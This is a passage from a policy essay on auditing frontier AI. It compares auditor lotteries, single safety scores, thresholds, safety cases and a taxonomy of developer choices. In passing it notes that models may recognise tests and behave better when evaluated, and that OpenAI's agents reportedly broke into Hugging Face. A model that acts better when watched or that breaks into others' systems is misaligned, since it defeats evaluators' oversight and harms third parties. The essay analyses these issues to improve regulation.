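Governments did little more. The researchers looked for policy responses to a wider set of 211 adverse findings and found documented responses to 40, only one of which involved binding action. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly where plants faced severe penalties. Most evaluators of frontier models have had no comparable penalties to back their findings, so better evaluations alone may not change much. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. A regulator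 could give a developer 30 days to fix a serious flaw or explain in confidence why it won't, and then have the auditor test any repair.

### Should the government choose?

One objection to letting a government choose the auditors is that officials may not know who can test a model for biological risks, and a lottery might send a cybersecurity firm to do it. But Gujarat's lottery included only certified auditors and gave more plants to firms with more teams, and an AI regulator could hold separate draws for each specialism. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit such complicated cases. A three-year assignment would let an auditor use what it learned in the first year without having to please the developer to keep the job.

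Delay is another worry, because a developer might have a model ready and no auditor to examine it. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by assigning auditors to companies before anyone knows which models the companies will release. Gujarat waited three years for a court to approve the reform, but the assignments themselves take little time because software makes them.

Capture is harder to prevent. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself, and a government with that view could fill the list with undemanding auditors. A government hostile to a particular company could fill it with harsh ones. A lottery stops officials from choosing the auditor for a particular company, but they still control who is on the list. Published entry requirements and a right of appeal would make that power easier to challenge. Auditors can also capture the system. 3ie suggests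 that the influence of existing auditors may be one reason Gujarat never started on-site back-checks.

Developers would probably object to giving their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. They could be allowed to reject one for a stated conflict of interest, with someone other than the developer deciding whether the conflict was real. An unlimited right of rejection would in effect let Larkfield choose its own auditor, since it could keep refusing until it drew one it liked.

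A state that isn't ready to assign auditors by lottery could let developers keep choosing their main auditor and send a randomly chosen second one to repeat part of each audit. This would be easier to add to the Illinois system and would catch some false results. But Duflo and colleagues expect these back-checks to have only a weak effect on their own, because an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient wherever the second auditor is unlikely to check.

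## Would regulators do better without a single number?

Better auditors can make the components of a safety score more accurate, but they can't settle whether to combine them into a single number. A regulator could enforce requirements for each component separately and publish no total, though it would lose some of the benefits of having one.

### The case for one number

A single grade is quick to read, and a minister can compare it from one year to the next. If a hospital buying an AI model and an insurer covering it get twelve results instead, they still have to decide how much each result counts. They will do this differently and without disclosing how, whereas critics can challenge a published formula.

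Every regulator ends up with something like a single score, because it either lets a model onto the market or doesn't. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a blueprint for licensing AI systems, argues that without such a verdict regulators can't scale up enforcement and insurers can't price the risk.

OpenAI made a similar case in November 2026, though for a measure of capability, not safety. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a first limit for "some key metric we can track across labs" and to cross it only after meeting an agreed goal for monitoring their models (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). OpenAI also writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it now makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

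### What one number leaves out

Pachocki's metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower result is better. On a fixed sample of company code, the result fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent OpenAI model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and the recent model about 47%.

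Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A regulator watching only perplexity would have thought there had been very little progress.

The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −240 for both. If one model divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their scores are 0.96 and 0.80. That difference of 0.16 is twice the reported gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but outsiders still couldn't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).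 A score that combines refusals, security and governance will be much harder to make comparable than perplexity, which has a one-line formula.

A composite score also lets good results offset bad ones, which is how Model B's weakness on biological weapons was hidden by its four good results. The score can also look more precise than any of its components. Suppose five components each have a margin of error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a margin of only about 2.2 points (5 divided by √5). But if the model recognises all five tests and behaves 10 points better in each, the average is also 10 points too high, and the margin of error doesn't account for this.

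Finally, a single score gives developers a target to optimize. If Larkfield needs two more points, it will look for the two that are easiest to gain, which may have nothing to do with its most serious risk.

### Thresholds that nothing crosses

The simplest alternative is a separate pass-or-fail threshold for each danger. OpenAI's first system, from 2023, was close to this. It graded each risk low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with their safeguards in place (CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023)). The highest individual risk set the overall level, so good results on one risk couldn't offset bad results on another. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* particularly praised this feature.

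OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the levels to two, High and Critical. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and listed nuclear and radiological risks as subjects for research, without the same thresholds. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria, including being measurable. This requirement is understandable, since nobody can enforce a threshold on something they can't measure, but it leaves some of the least understood dangers without a threshold.

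A developer can also write a threshold that looks strict but is hard to reach. Suppose Larkfield promises extra protections for any model that gives a novice at least an even chance of completing all five steps of making a biological weapon. Its new model raises the novice's chance to 80% on each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so Larkfield adds no protections. The threshold won't apply until the chance on each step reaches about 87%. An even-chance threshold for any single step would have applied at 50%.

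An auditor can test whether a threshold works by giving the test to someone who should cross it, such as an experienced specialist working on a harmless version of the task. If the specialist fails, the threshold is too high to protect anyone. This check is especially useful in Europe, where companies that follow the Code of Practice decide in advance how much risk they will accept (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). It won't stop a developer from weakening a good threshold later, so the auditor also needs earlier versions of the threshold.

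### Profiles that companies can quote from

A regulator could instead publish each component score without a total, much as a food label lists fat, sugar and salt separately. A hospital and a bank could then each look at the results that matter to them.

But companies would choose which results to advertise. In an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic had a C+ overall but A-minuses in two domains, according to Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*. A company with those results could truthfully advertise only the A-minuses.

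When test results are reported separately, almost every developer will have a good one to advertise by chance alone. Suppose ten equally safe developers take 20 independent tests, and chance decides who comes first in each. Each developer has an 88% chance of coming first at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), so nearly all of them can claim to lead the industry in some kind of safety. A regulator could require anyone who quotes one result to print the others beside it. That would address selective quotation in marketing, but developers could still lobby for extra components that every model passes easily, until a bad result was one of 40 and easy to overlook.

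### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a model won't help novices make biological weapons, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. International standards already recommend such arguments for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste (*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018)). An important advantage for AI is that a safety case requires the developer to explain why a test result matters, which a score does not.

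But a long argument can hide weak evidence. Suppose Larkfield's case depends on 40 smaller claims, all of which have to be true. Thirty-nine are certain, but the last, that attackers won't get around a filter, has a 50% chance of being false. The conclusion is then just as uncertain, even though nearly the whole document is sound. An auditor who checks eight claims at random has an 80% chance of missing the bad one. It would be better to ask Larkfield's engineers which claim they are least sure of.

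Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in an assurance argument, which would bring back the single number. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support a technique with an example that produces a plausible answer rather than with an experiment.

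### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The year before, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case in which they claimed that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, examined how the safety case was drawn up.

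The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. A suitable assessment would have identified the risks from later modifications, including the one for air-to-air refuelling, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise, according to the Review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

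Two details of the Nimrod safety case should worry anyone who plans to audit one for AI. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open, meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them. An auditor could have discovered this by counting. QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, supported it without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by the staff who ran the system (Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six such principles). He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind the writers to look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but not the new name (*5 years on from Haddon-Cave*, a 2014 presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA).

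An AI developer could easily repeat the "safe anyway" mistake. Millions of people may have used a model for a year without a disaster, but that is weak evidence of what will happen once the developer connects it to new tools.

### Do safety cases look for the wrong evidence?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the safety case form itself is partly to blame. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, compares safety cases with other ways of certifying dangerous systems. Her best-known objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a regulator who reads their argument may start to think as they do. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying that writing a safety case without this bias is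 extremely difficult, or even impossible.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that most other safety activities lack proof too, since nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

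Other engineers doubt that the bias is any worse under safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list discussion from 2014, one wrote that the assessors he respected approached safety cases the same way others approached the certification of civil aircraft. Some companies presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems.

The evidence on safety cases is inconclusive because it comes from experience and a few accidents, not controlled comparisons. The Nimrod safety case failed much as Leveson would expect, but a checklist that left out refuelling would have missed the same danger. Checklists can also be gamed, as when Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by detecting that they were being tested. The sensible response is to keep the safety case and pay someone else to write the opposing case, with access to the same evidence.

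### Safety cases for AI

In 2024, staff at the UK AI Security Institute helped write a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, then chooses test tasks that are easier than the real attacks. If the model fails these tasks, it presumably can't do the harder ones. The argument is easy to follow, and an auditor can challenge it at clear points, for example by using better elicitation to get the model to succeed at a task. But once the model passes the tasks, the developer can't use this argument. It then has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misbehave, and both are harder to show.

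After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, 28 September 2026). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). They would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. Staff would also write dissents imagining how a run might go wrong, which seems a good partial answer to Leveson.

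In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. The safety cases cover training but not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of remaining risks, presumably because the worst risk may not be listed. The managers with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so a regulator would still need someone independent to read the case. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI suggests a manageable way to do this, starting from four short claims,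 including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. An outsider can refute a claim like that with one good counterexample.

### A public list of choices

Scores, thresholds and safety cases all depend on judgements that can be mistaken for technical facts. In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed a public list of these judgements, which she calls a taxonomy. It would cover every stage from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Developers would also record the principle behind each decision, and the EU's AI Office could see which developers consistently made unusual choices.

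One entry would define what counts as conclusive. Suppose two independent teams attack Larkfield's model, and each has a 50% chance of success. The chance of a bad result is 75% if one successful attack counts against the model, but 25% if Larkfield requires both teams to succeed.

Another entry would be the rule for when testing stops. If attackers need 100 hours on average to defeat Larkfield's safeguards, and success is equally likely in every hour, Larkfield has a 61% chance of finding no successful attacks in 50 hours but only a 5% chance in 300. "No successful attacks" is therefore a much weaker claim after 50 hours. The AI Office should collect these entries before testing starts, because a developer that has already seen good results can easily find a reason to stop.

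Some of the choices on the list would never appear in a test report. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developer intends). Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. She thinks such decisions may be defensible, but outsiders can contest them only if they can see that the developer made a choice.

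Developers could still make a crucial choice at a step the taxonomy does not list. The taxonomy also has no pass mark, so a developer could disclose that it stopped testing after an hour without breaking any rule. A regulator would need to use the taxonomy alongside rules it can enforce.

### When a grade can sit on top

Nobody has tried all these forms on the same AI developers, so the ratings in this table are judgements:

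| Form | Comparability | Resistance to gaming | Cost of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | High if everyone takes the same tests | Low; developers can pursue the cheapest points | Low for the arithmetic, high for the components |
| Separate thresholds | High if the regulator sets them, low if developers do | Medium; a threshold may be out of reach | Medium; most work goes on results near the line |
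| Profile of components | High for each line, with no overall ranking | Medium; companies can quote the best lines | High; every line needs checking |
| Safety case | Low; each argument is different | Medium; there is no fixed test to train for, but weak claims can hide | Highest; experts have to read and challenge all of it |
| Taxonomy of choices | High for methods, none for results | Low on its own; it has no pass mark | Low to read, higher to check against records |

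A regulator could set thresholds for the dangers it can test, demand safety cases for those it can't, and still publish a grade for people who will read only that.

Saparning's blueprint has a similar structure. It gives an AI system five scores, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approves the system only if every score reaches its own minimum. Where safety is critical, the low end of the margin of error must also reach the minimum, so a score of 82 plus or minus 4 would fail a minimum of 80. However, Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm but requires it to be high, so a harmless system would be refused unless the scorer reversed the scale.

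A summary grade is safest when it has no legal effect. The thresholds should decide whether a developer may release a model, and a good grade should not earn the developer a lighter inspection, as a five-star rating now can for an American nursing home. Buyers will still care about the grade, so developers will still try to raise it. The regulator should withhold it from any model that fails a threshold or has a component score that is still unsettled, as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was. Wherever the grade appears, the worst component score should appear next to it. If Larkfield wanted to advertise its B, it would have to show on the same line its D on refusing dangerous requests when using tools.
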